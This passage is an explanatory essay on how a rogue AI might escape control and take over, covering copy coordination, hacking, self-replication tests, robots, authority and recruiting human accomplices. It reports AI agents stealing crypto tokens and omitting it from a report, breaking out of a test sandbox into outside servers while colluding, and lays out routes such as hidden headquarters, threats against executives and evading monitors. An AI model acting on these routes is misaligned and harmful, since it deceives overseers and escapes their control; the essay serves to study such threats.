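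A new copy of an AI model starts with everything the model has learned. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that copies can also start with the same working notes and share code and experimental results immediately. If one copy spends a month learning how a bank's payment system works, a thousand others can use its notes to continue the work.

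A human population takes decades to double, but the world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Better software and chip design also let each unit of capacity run more copies of an AI. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents rose much faster over a year than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Karnofsky expects the copies to increase their numbers even faster by earning money to rent more hardware and finding ways to run more copies on each chip. Their population could then quickly reach billions.

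### Chips and electricity

Every copy of an AI needs chips to run on, and people own the chips. AI chips are also hard to make in secret. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processors. To run more copies, a rogue AI would have to rent chips, break into other people's computers or misuse the chips it was already running on. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so an AI that took full control of one developer's hardware would still lack most of the world's total.

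Each copy uses little electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers assumed that 480,000 such chips were running models. These figures imply about 80 watts per worker, roughly what a resting human body uses. But the total is large and concentrated in a few places. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses. A data centre that uses even a tenth of that is hard to hide, and its power can easily be cut off.

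Karnofsky accepts that the threat of being switched off would make things harder for the AIs, but doubts it would stop them. They could behave well while companies put them to work throughout the economy, and wait for a good opportunity, as rebels often do before a revolution. Meanwhile, they would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers safely and eventually build weapons. Human allies might rent one for them. The AIs might also find security holes in a company's servers and use the machines for themselves while appearing to work for the company.

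Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger. If companies ran only a few human-level systems, the world would have unused computing power, a situation he describes with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped could spread through that computing power.

However, the headquarters weakens the argument from numbers, because an AI in hiding can use only as much hardware as it can get without attracting attention, probably a small part of the world's supply. The hundreds of millions of copies are available only while people believe the copies are working for them. A headquarters might still be enough to begin with, particularly if copies elsewhere refused to help the defenders once a conflict started. Karnofsky also expects that people who could see the AIs there gathering resources might still disagree about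 how serious the threat was and hesitate to attack.

### Shared mistakes and the cost of coordination

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the judgements of many copies is only about as accurate as averaging 1/ρ independent judgements. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million copies would judge a question no better than ten independent advisers of the same ability.

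This matters more for decisions, such as whether a plan will work, than for routine labour, because a million copies can still write a million different emails. It also helps the defenders, since a trick that fools one copy will probably fool many. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain.

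Even varied teams would have trouble dividing up some kinds of work. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. Many AI experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones. Copies working at the same time have to avoid repeating each other's work and then combine their results. Better tools can ease these problems, as Trammell notes with the example of Anthropic's teams of cooperating agents, but at any given time only a limited number of copies can usefully work on one project.

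A plan for taking over the world would include some tasks that AI copies could divide among themselves and others that they would have to do step by step. Copies could search for security holes in thousands of companies at once, because each search is mostly independent of the others. Their numbers would help much less in developing a new weapon that needed a long series of tests.

### Would the copies act as one side?

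Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate. He does not explain in detail how, although he notes that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

Copies of a model start with the same weights, so if training gave one copy a certain goal, it probably gave the others that goal too. The copies might hardly need to communicate, because each could predict whether the others would join a revolt by considering what it would do in their place, and it would often be right. Trammell expects that AI models, unlike human researchers, will not be tempted to leave a leading company to start a competitor. Systems from rival developers would have less in common, but they might still resemble each other more than they resemble people, because developers use similar training methods and much of the same text.

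However, identical copies can want different things. If each copy wants to keep itself running, two copies on an overcrowded server are rivals. A copy that has spent weeks managing a hospital's supplies also has different instructions and notes from one that trades shares, and it might respond differently to an invitation to rebel. Companies also build their systems to serve competing interests. People might not benefit from a split, though, because AIs that fought each other could still ignore what humans wanted.

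Developers could reward copies that report plots. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that AI agents with different designs, goals and training could monitor each other and act as whistleblowers. Suppose each agent invited to join a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The plot would have about a 37% chance of staying secret if 100 agents were invited, and almost no chance if 1,000 were.

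But copies of one model would not decide independently. If one copy would keep quiet about a plot, most of the others probably would too, so the plot could spread to millions of copies without being reported. Their similarity could also expose the plot, because if one copy would report it, nearly all of them would. Since copies may keep the same secrets and are poor at checking each other's judgement, developers have good reason to monitor them with a different model, preferably one trained differently. Developers can also test copies with fake invitations to join a plot, but a copy that recognises the test may report a plot it would otherwise have joined.

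### How much ability would each copy need?

If the copies acted together, their speed and shared knowledge might make them far more capable than their opponents, even if no copy were smarter than the smartest person. Without those advantages, they probably couldn't win by numbers alone. Even 300 million copies would face about 5 billion people of working age, who would have far more resources and could run AI copies loyal to them.

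The copies could also use their numbers to become more intelligent. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies together had about 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. If AI could do all of a researcher's job, one company could put hundreds of times as many workers on improving AI. Trammell argues that the result would depend on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining research improved. If they kept up with the growing number of AI researchers, there could be an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. If they fell somewhat behind, the explosion would be slower, and if they fell far behind, progress might speed up once and then stay at a steady rate.

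Researchers have barely begun to measure whether AI systems could win by numbers and speed alone. If an intelligence explosion happened, AI systems would soon progress from human level to superintelligence. People would have to deal with a vast population of human-level copies for many years only if progress levelled off.

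## How could an AI that exists only as software act on the physical world?

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with internet access could do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. People often object that an AI could not take over because a program has no hands to fire a gun or repair a power line, but powerful people rarely do these things themselves either. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

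An AI could pay or persuade people to act for it. It could also get money, break into computers, copy itself onto more machines, control robots, or use authority that an organisation has given it. Getting money and breaking into computers depend mostly on the AI's ability. Copying itself also requires scarce hardware, building robots requires factories and time, and authority lasts only as long as people allow it.

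### Money

An AI with money could rent servers, order equipment and hire contractors who never meet their client. Karnofsky suggests it could earn the money through research and financial trading. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked the public for realistic ways an AI might gain physical resources (*Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*). One contributor imagined an AI that posed as thousands of different people and took online freelance work. It would use its income to fund useful inventions, and the inventors would think they had found a generous investor.

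AI models already have some of the necessary skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests that use simplified versions of real tasks, such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models did better at getting money and computing power than at the later steps needed to survive outside a developer's control.

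*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model to get a cryptocurrency app working on a test network, which charged fees in test tokens. The model failed to get free tokens, so it checked 362 wallets, found one it could open and spent the tokens in it. It left this out of its final report. The tokens were worth almost nothing, but OpenAI took three months to discover the theft.

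Larger thefts would be harder to hide, so an AI that wanted a lot of money might do better to earn it honestly. Money would be much less useful once people knew they were in a conflict, because banks could freeze the AI's accounts and suppliers could refuse its orders.

### Breaking into computers

A successful hacker can get money, secret information, hardware to run on and control of any machinery connected to the network. About fifty experts who met in July 2025 broadly agreed that AI had so far helped attackers only incrementally, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). AI agents could then finish roughly half of software tasks that took about an hour, and were less reliable on tasks that took many hours or days.

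A year later, AI agents carried out an intrusion that lasted for days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills in July 2026, with reduced safeguards and on virtual computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got online and ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, nine days after the agents started using stolen Hugging Face credentials.

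The agents also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They shared discoveries, divided up the work and at one point waited at another agent's request. They were trying to cheat on a very difficult test, not to gain power over anyone. They also got in each other's way, and their efforts did not improve their scores. Still, the incident is good evidence that AI agents can break into well-run companies and coordinate without anyone telling them to.

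AI models are quickly getting better at hacking. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks they could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By 2026 it had found that the length was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing.

Software also has plenty of flaws for them to find. Google's threat researchers reported 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so exploitation has grown but remains rare. A researcher quoted in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) says AI has so far been more useful for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

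That is only partly reassuring. Criminals leave most flaws alone because, as the experts at the 2025 meeting noted, their existing methods already make plenty of money. An AI that wanted to control as many computers as possible would have a reason to exploit far more flaws. Repairs are also slow. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had reported 37,966 possible flaws by November, and its public record marked only 217 as fixed. Some of these reports were duplicates or mistakes, and the maintainers of one widely used program, curl, rejected 19 of the 34 they received.

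Damaging a system by hacking is easier than taking useful control of it. A sceptic in the 2014 discussion gave the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Whoever released it could not have used it to make Iran's nuclear programme build weapons for them. Another contributor replied that anyone who can destroy a thing can control it by making threats. Threats might work on a government that had no other way to protect its cities, but they would also reveal that there was an enemy. Hacking gives more lasting control over machines that people already operate remotely, such as drones and warehouse robots.

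### Running on more machines

An AI that runs only on its developer's servers is easy to switch off. If it had copies elsewhere, people would have to find and stop every one.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could make such copies. Each agent was told to break into another computer, copy a model's weights onto it and start the model running. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The results below are for successive versions of Claude and GPT, and leave out attempts in which the model refused the task.

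| Model | Released | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The researchers had the Claude and GPT models copy Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights are public, because the developers of Claude and GPT keep their own models' weights secret. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of attempts. In another experiment, the researchers gave it a single instruction on a machine in Canada. Within three hours it had spread to the United States, from there to Finland, and from Finland to India, with no further help.

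The targets were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no other defences, and kept login details where real websites rarely do. The researchers also told the agents where to find each target and made sure it had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding computers that had such chips and were easy to break into.

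A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a copy makes n attempts to spread before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it leaves an average of

R = np

new copies. The population grows if R is greater than 1. In the experiments, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and organisations typically take about ten days to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days, so the population would grow if more than about 0.4% of them succeeded. In the tests, copies of copies of a larger Qwen model still succeeded 6% of the time. Nobody knows the rate against real targets, and it would fall as the copies used up the vulnerable machines.

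The strongest models would have more trouble spreading than a small Qwen model, because they need more hardware and a rogue one would first have to steal its own weights. It might instead try to train a replacement by teaching a new model to behave as it does. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can reproduce in similar ways, but that teaching a successor remains technically and economically infeasible for a large one. A powerful AI could still use small public models as helpers on machines that could not run it.

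An AI that copies itself also has to keep the copy running. The UK AI Security Institute tests a wider range of the skills needed for self-replication, and the best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The models did worst at setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to those machines. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate without being prompted.

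### Robots and automated factories

Robots would let an AI do physical work without persuading people to help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does. They point to recent progress from training robot-control systems in simulation, where a system can practise much faster than in the real world. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent AI could make existing robots far more useful. It might take control of them by hacking or by deceiving their operators, or companies might put it in charge. Karnofsky adds that AIs could work with people to manufacture robots with hidden ways for the AIs to take over.

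The market for humanoid robots offers some support for this claim. Yu (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* that manufacturers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026. They shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, and most of the growth came from service work in places such as theme parks and shops. A Chinese industry body counted far more in the first half of the year, with over 40,000 shipped from China alone (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

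Few humanoid robots do much work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of a robotics company, that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has sold humanoids commercially for longer than its rivals, had three robots at its flagship customer and total revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

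There are already many thousands of robots with arms and legs that nobody has found a serious use for. Better software could change that quickly, because one program can control a whole fleet. Amazon runs a single robot-control model on 500 machines. But we can't tell from the sales figures that software is the only problem, since the price, or hands and batteries that wear out too soon, may also put customers off.

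Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that software limits what each robot can do, but an AI that solved that problem tomorrow would still have very few robots. Even if every humanoid shipped in 2026 worked perfectly, together they would roughly match the workforce of one very large car plant. If manufacturers shipped 60,000 in 2026 and doubled output every year, they would not reach a million a year until about 2030. A superintelligence might speed this up by designing better factories, but someone would still have to build the first of them.

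Older industrial robots are much more common and much less flexible. An AI that took over a car factory could make cars until the parts ran out. To make drones instead, it would need different materials, new tools and people to install them.

### Authority

An AI can act through systems that their owners have asked it to run, without having to break into them. The UK AI Security Institute studied over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the share of new tools that let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, and not just read data, grew.

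Armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets, and some drones in the war in Ukraine can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with their operator. Most of these systems are narrow, and a rogue AI would have to take them over before it could use them. Karnofsky expects that more general AI systems may eventually operate military drones and aircraft directly. They could then defend a piece of territory, or offer their help to a government in return for protection.

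If an AI ran a company, its employees would probably refuse an obviously murderous order, but much of the preparation for a takeover could look like ordinary business. A sceptic in the 2014 discussion argued that such an AI could negotiate a merger but could not tell the company's scientists to start mass-producing nerve gas. Another contributor replied that an AI in charge of a company like Google could buy robot manufacturers or invest heavily in biotechnology without explaining why, and outsiders would probably come up with sensible reasons themselves.

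People can also withdraw an AI's authority. Once OpenAI understood what its agents had done in July, it stopped the tests, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed other training. It could do so because it noticed in time and still controlled the hardware. An AI that wrote all the reports its managers read would be more likely to keep its authority, because the managers would rely on it to tell them when something was wrong.

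Requiring human approval has a similar weakness. An officer who must approve every strike can reject a bad target, but if the officer knows about the target only from an AI's summary, the AI has considerable influence over the decision.

### How much would slow physical trials hold an AI back?

An AI might need better weapons or robots than people have. Sceptics argue that it could not develop them just by thinking, because new technology needs physical tests that take time. Suppose these tests take up a share s of the time a project needs, and an AI does everything else k times faster than people. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

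1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If physical tests take up half of a project's time, an AI that thinks infinitely fast can at most double the project's speed. If they take up a tenth, the project can go at most ten times as fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this problem by relying on simulation, which could replace some of the tests. An AI could also save time by running tests in parallel, but it would need a lot more equipment. Suppose an engineer improves a motor through 30 week-long rounds of testing. A bigger laboratory that tested 100 designs in every round might need only five rounds, and so finish in five weeks. Each round would still last a week, though, and the laboratory would need 100 test rigs.

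Simulation works best where people already understand the science. The mechanics of a walking robot are well known, so a control program can learn a great deal in simulation before it moves a real leg. Living cells are much harder to simulate, because nobody knows all the reactions inside them. An AI would have to measure some of those reactions before it could rely on its simulations.

AI can already speed up some parts of biology research more than others. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI could help cut the time needed to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, from weeks to days, though the models could not yet do the whole design reliably. They could also write laboratory instructions in seconds, where an expert would need several hours, and were up to 90% better than experts at helping people work out why an experiment had gone wrong. Better advice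 could reduce the number of failed experiments, but cells would still take just as long to grow.

Yudkowsky once proposed a scenario, quoted in the 2014 request, that relies on very little testing. An AI learns to design proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and gets someone to mix them. The proteins form a tiny machine that builds better machines. AI has since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but nobody has built a machine like this. That is weak evidence that the later steps are the hard ones. It is even weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might find designs that no current system could.

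One sceptic mocked stories of AI takeover by setting one in 1920, where an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone faster than any human clerk. The parody illustrates that much of the AI's power in these stories comes from future technology. An AI would have to develop that technology before using it, and people might develop it too.

Slow trials matter less to an AI that can wait. Another contributor suggested that such an AI might stay hidden for 50 years while human engineers built what it needed. But a long wait would give people more time to discover it and other developers more time to build a rival AI.

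They also matter less if existing technology is enough. Stealing money and taking over existing drones require no new science. Growing something in a laboratory does require physical work, but robots don't necessarily have to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

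## Who would help an AI against other people?

The assistants in that laboratory might know they were making a weapon, or they might believe they were working on a vaccine and so have no reason to refuse or to warn anyone. Motive also affects what help a person can offer, since someone who runs errands for $25 is unlikely to command an army. The table sorts possible accomplices by motive.

| Motive | What they could supply | What would make them stop |
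|---|---|---|
| Pay, for a task whose purpose they do not know | Errands, deliveries, online accounts | Late payment, or learning the purpose |
| A false belief about the purpose | Months of skilled work, and their good name | Discovering the lie |
| Fear of a threat | Passwords, access, official decisions | Finding someone who can protect them |
| Attachment to the AI | Public support, money, a place to run a copy | Losing their trust in it |
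| A belief that AI should replace humanity | Expert help, given knowingly | Deciding that this AI is a poor successor |
| Hope of gaining power | Soldiers, land, data centres, legal protection | A better offer, or fear that the AI will turn on them |

One person can have several of these motives, and the motives can change. Someone paid to open bank accounts for a stranger has probably broken the law, so the stranger can later blackmail them into doing more instead of paying them.

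### Errands for an unknown client

AISafety.info suggests that paying people may be the most straightforward way for an AI to persuade them. AI agents can already do this through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, where they can post tasks, choose workers and pay them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, from moving objects to driving cars. Usually, a person gives the agent a task and the agent hands parts of it to workers, who may know nothing about that person.

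Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. At least 99 came through channels meant for software. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the tasks drew almost 51,000 applications. An account called "Cursor Agent" offered parts of a programming job, and another requested an urgent delivery. Both looked like AI agents, though a person may have been directing them. Workers could not tell whether a client was an AI, because the site labelled the client as human on 300 of the tasks, including all 99 from the software channels.

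About one task in six involved abuse, such as opening fake accounts or impersonating someone. At $12 per worker, a client could buy 100 accounts for $1,200. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 tasks, only one of them by mistake, but the site had no such filter.

These rules would catch a request for a hundred fake accounts but not a request to collect a parcel, even if the parcel were part of a dangerous plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters need to account for how harmless-looking tasks combine. That would be difficult if a client spread the tasks over several websites.

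The same paper warns against generalising from one website over a short period. The figures are also better evidence that people apply for such jobs than that the jobs get done, because 35 of the 37 tasks that clients had marked as completed had no worker on record.

Once someone has delivered a parcel for an unknown client, quitting can't undo the delivery. In longer jobs, workers would quit if the money stopped, and many would quit if they learned what the work was for. Paid workers would therefore be most useful to an AI before anyone knew there was a conflict. After that, an anonymous offer of $500 to move some equipment would look much more suspicious, although some people would probably still take it.

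### The front research centre

People who believe in their work will do more for an employer than run errands. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian influence campaign that set up a "Social Research Center" in Latin America. The centre claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora, but the campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the campaign recruited local researchers, apparently without telling them about the Russian connection. OpenAI concluded that they "had no idea" who they were working for. They did their research in good faith and seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

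People organised this operation. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they mostly used it to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI said the operation closely resembled those from before AI. The case therefore cannot show that an AI could set up such an organisation or keep it running.

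It is better evidence about the staff. The operators seem to have controlled the centre through an invented person, and the employees worked conscientiously anyway. An AI could play a similar role if it could pay salaries, answer questions convincingly and manage a team for months without arousing suspicion.

The same report describes an Iranian campaign whose operators deceived editors by offering articles under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. NPR adds that false stories in established outlets seem to have reached more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts. An AI that wanted people to believe something could likewise use an editor's reputation without the editor's knowledge.

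Deceived helpers are loyal only until they discover the lie. They could then seriously endanger the AI, because they would be angry and might know names, addresses and payment details that investigators could use.

AI systems have also drawn crowds. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It mentions AI models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These people only wanted entertainment. A crowd like this might block a street for an hour, but few of its members would take risks for whoever had invited them.

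### How well AI persuades people

An AI might also persuade people to help it knowingly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders across almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted their ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

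| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. The group had chosen the topics together, and each debater had spent about eight hours researching them. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

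The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

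The AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again after five to ten months. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone might try to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested covert persuasion during ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

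This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect, though a more sensitive three-question scale detected a small shift. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and that conversation moved support by 21 points.

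Covert persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had chosen one that would be easy to raise and added features that steered users towards economic topics. More frequent exposure did not seem to help much either. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

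Users also seem to have noticed that something was wrong. They rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues deliberately gave it restrained instructions. A pushier chatbot might have changed more minds, but it would have been easier to detect.

### From changing minds to recruiting accomplices

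People lose nothing by agreeing with a policy, and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. Someone who helps attack other people could lose their freedom and friends, and most people would also have strong moral objections. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how many people an AI could recruit for serious harm.

Changes in people's opinions are a poor guide to their actions, even actions much smaller than helping an AI against other people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no correlation between AI's effects on people's attitudes and its effects on their behaviour.

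The averages also hide what a recruiter would most want to know, which is how many unusual people would agree. Suppose an AI asked n people to help with something terrible, and all of them refused. The true rate of agreement, p, could still be as high as the value at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is about 3/n. For 3,160 people, that is roughly one in a thousand. Among 100 million chatbot users, it would amount to about 95,000 people. An experiment as large as the one by Velez and colleagues could not distinguish a world with no willing accomplices from one with tens of thousands of them.

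The AI would still have to find these people. If it asked everyone, it would alert about a thousand people for every one who agreed, and some of them would report it. A chatbot that people confide in could choose more carefully, because it might know who was lonely, deep in debt or furious with an employer. It could ask for small favours first, then ask for help only from the people who granted them.

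Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it. This is a useful safeguard for a company's public chatbot, but it would help less against a rogue AI writing to people from servers no auditor knew about.

Persuasion wears off, which matters more for some jobs than for others. Someone who lets a stranger into a building needs to stay persuaded for only a few minutes, while someone who hides servers in a barn must stay persuaded for months. The AI would probably have to keep talking to the person hiding the servers, and it would have plenty of time to do so, since a separate copy could talk to each accomplice. Neither research team tested open persuasion that continued for months, so these results don't show whether it would keep working.

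### Helpers who know they are helping an AI

An AI could use threats to get help from people it could never hire. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes that AIs might threaten political leaders or the chief executives of companies that run many AIs. A frightened chief executive could delay a shutdown, which even a large number of couriers could not do. Researchers cannot ethically blackmail volunteers, so they have not tested threats in experiments as they have persuasion.

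People who act out of fear are probably the least reliable accomplices. They want to escape the AI and would have a strong reason to betray it once the police or another government could protect them. An AI that could read their messages and listen through their phones might discover a betrayal in time, but it would have to keep watching them.

Users who are attached to an AI would help it willingly. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered people less, users demanded it back "in droves", according to the supplement to If Anyone Builds It. This surprised several OpenAI researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that GPT-4o had not been trying to gain supporters, and ask what a smart AI could achieve if it did try.

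The protests are weak evidence that such users would become accomplices in a takeover, because asking a company to keep a product is legal and harms nobody. But similar protests could help a dangerous AI by making its developer reluctant to switch it off. The protesters would only have to believe that the AI was harmless and that the company was treating it, or them, unfairly. They would not have to side with it against humanity, or even know that there was a conflict.

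Users who are attached to the AI might also keep helping it for longer than paid workers would, because they would hear the evidence against it from strangers, while the AI could give them its own explanation every day. Most would presumably stop helping if they came to believe it would hurt people they loved.

A few people might help even if they understood exactly what the AI intended. Karnofsky says he often hears the objection that it might be fine, or even good, for AIs to defeat humanity, since AIs have rights too. He replies that they may deserve rights, but that AIs running the world would pursue whatever goals they happened to have, which might have nothing to do with anything people value.

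Few of the people who raise this objection would act on it. Anyone who did could be very useful to the AI, because it could tell them its real plan and ask for expert help. An employee of an AI company, for example, might steal a model's weights or turn off its monitoring. Such helpers would not leave because they learned about the takeover, but they might leave if they learned that the AI had no interest in art, happiness or whatever else they hoped it would preserve.

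Leaders could give an AI far more help than any of these people, because others obey them. Karnofsky imagines an AI winning a government's protection by offering its help. The country's leader might see such an AI as a weapon against a rival rather than an enemy of humanity. Soldiers and officials would follow the leader's orders as usual, so the AI could gain thousands of helpers by persuading one person.

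Leaders would have good reason to use such a system even without a deal. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could concentrate influence among those who already have the most resources, such as states and large companies, or among the developers who control the AI. A leader who depended on an AI to win elections or make military plans might ignore signs that it was becoming dangerous.

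Leaders can also change sides quickly, bringing their soldiers with them. An AI could promise to treat its allies well after a takeover. Karnofsky thinks such promises might be genuine, but an ally would have to judge whether to believe them. Local rulers faced a similar judgment when they joined the Spanish conquests in the Americas.

### How many accomplices would a plan need?

Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" might need only a few people at first. The AIs could give them valuable inventions and instructions for making money. Because the property would officially belong to these people, the authorities might find it hard to notice the danger. Holding territory against an army would take many more people, unless the AI had robots or drones to fight.

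Simple tasks do not need reliable workers if the AI can hire several people for each one. Suppose a plan requires 20 errands, and each worker has a 60% chance of doing the job properly, independently of the others. With one worker per errand, the chance that all 20 get done is 0.6^20, or about 0.004%. With five workers per errand, the chance is

(1 − 0.4^5)^20,

or about 81%. At $25 each, the hundred workers would cost $2,500. This method suits errands such as photographing a building or buying a common spare part. It would not work if the workers got in each other's way, or if five people making the same request attracted attention.

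Hiring extra people is much harder when the work requires rare skills. Experts are also more likely to recognise what they are making. If an AI could guide an untrained person through the work, it would have far more possible accomplices.

### Could a few laboratory assistants be enough?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far AI could make up for a lack of laboratory skill. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working without human guidance on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of the time, without some of the usual safety filters.

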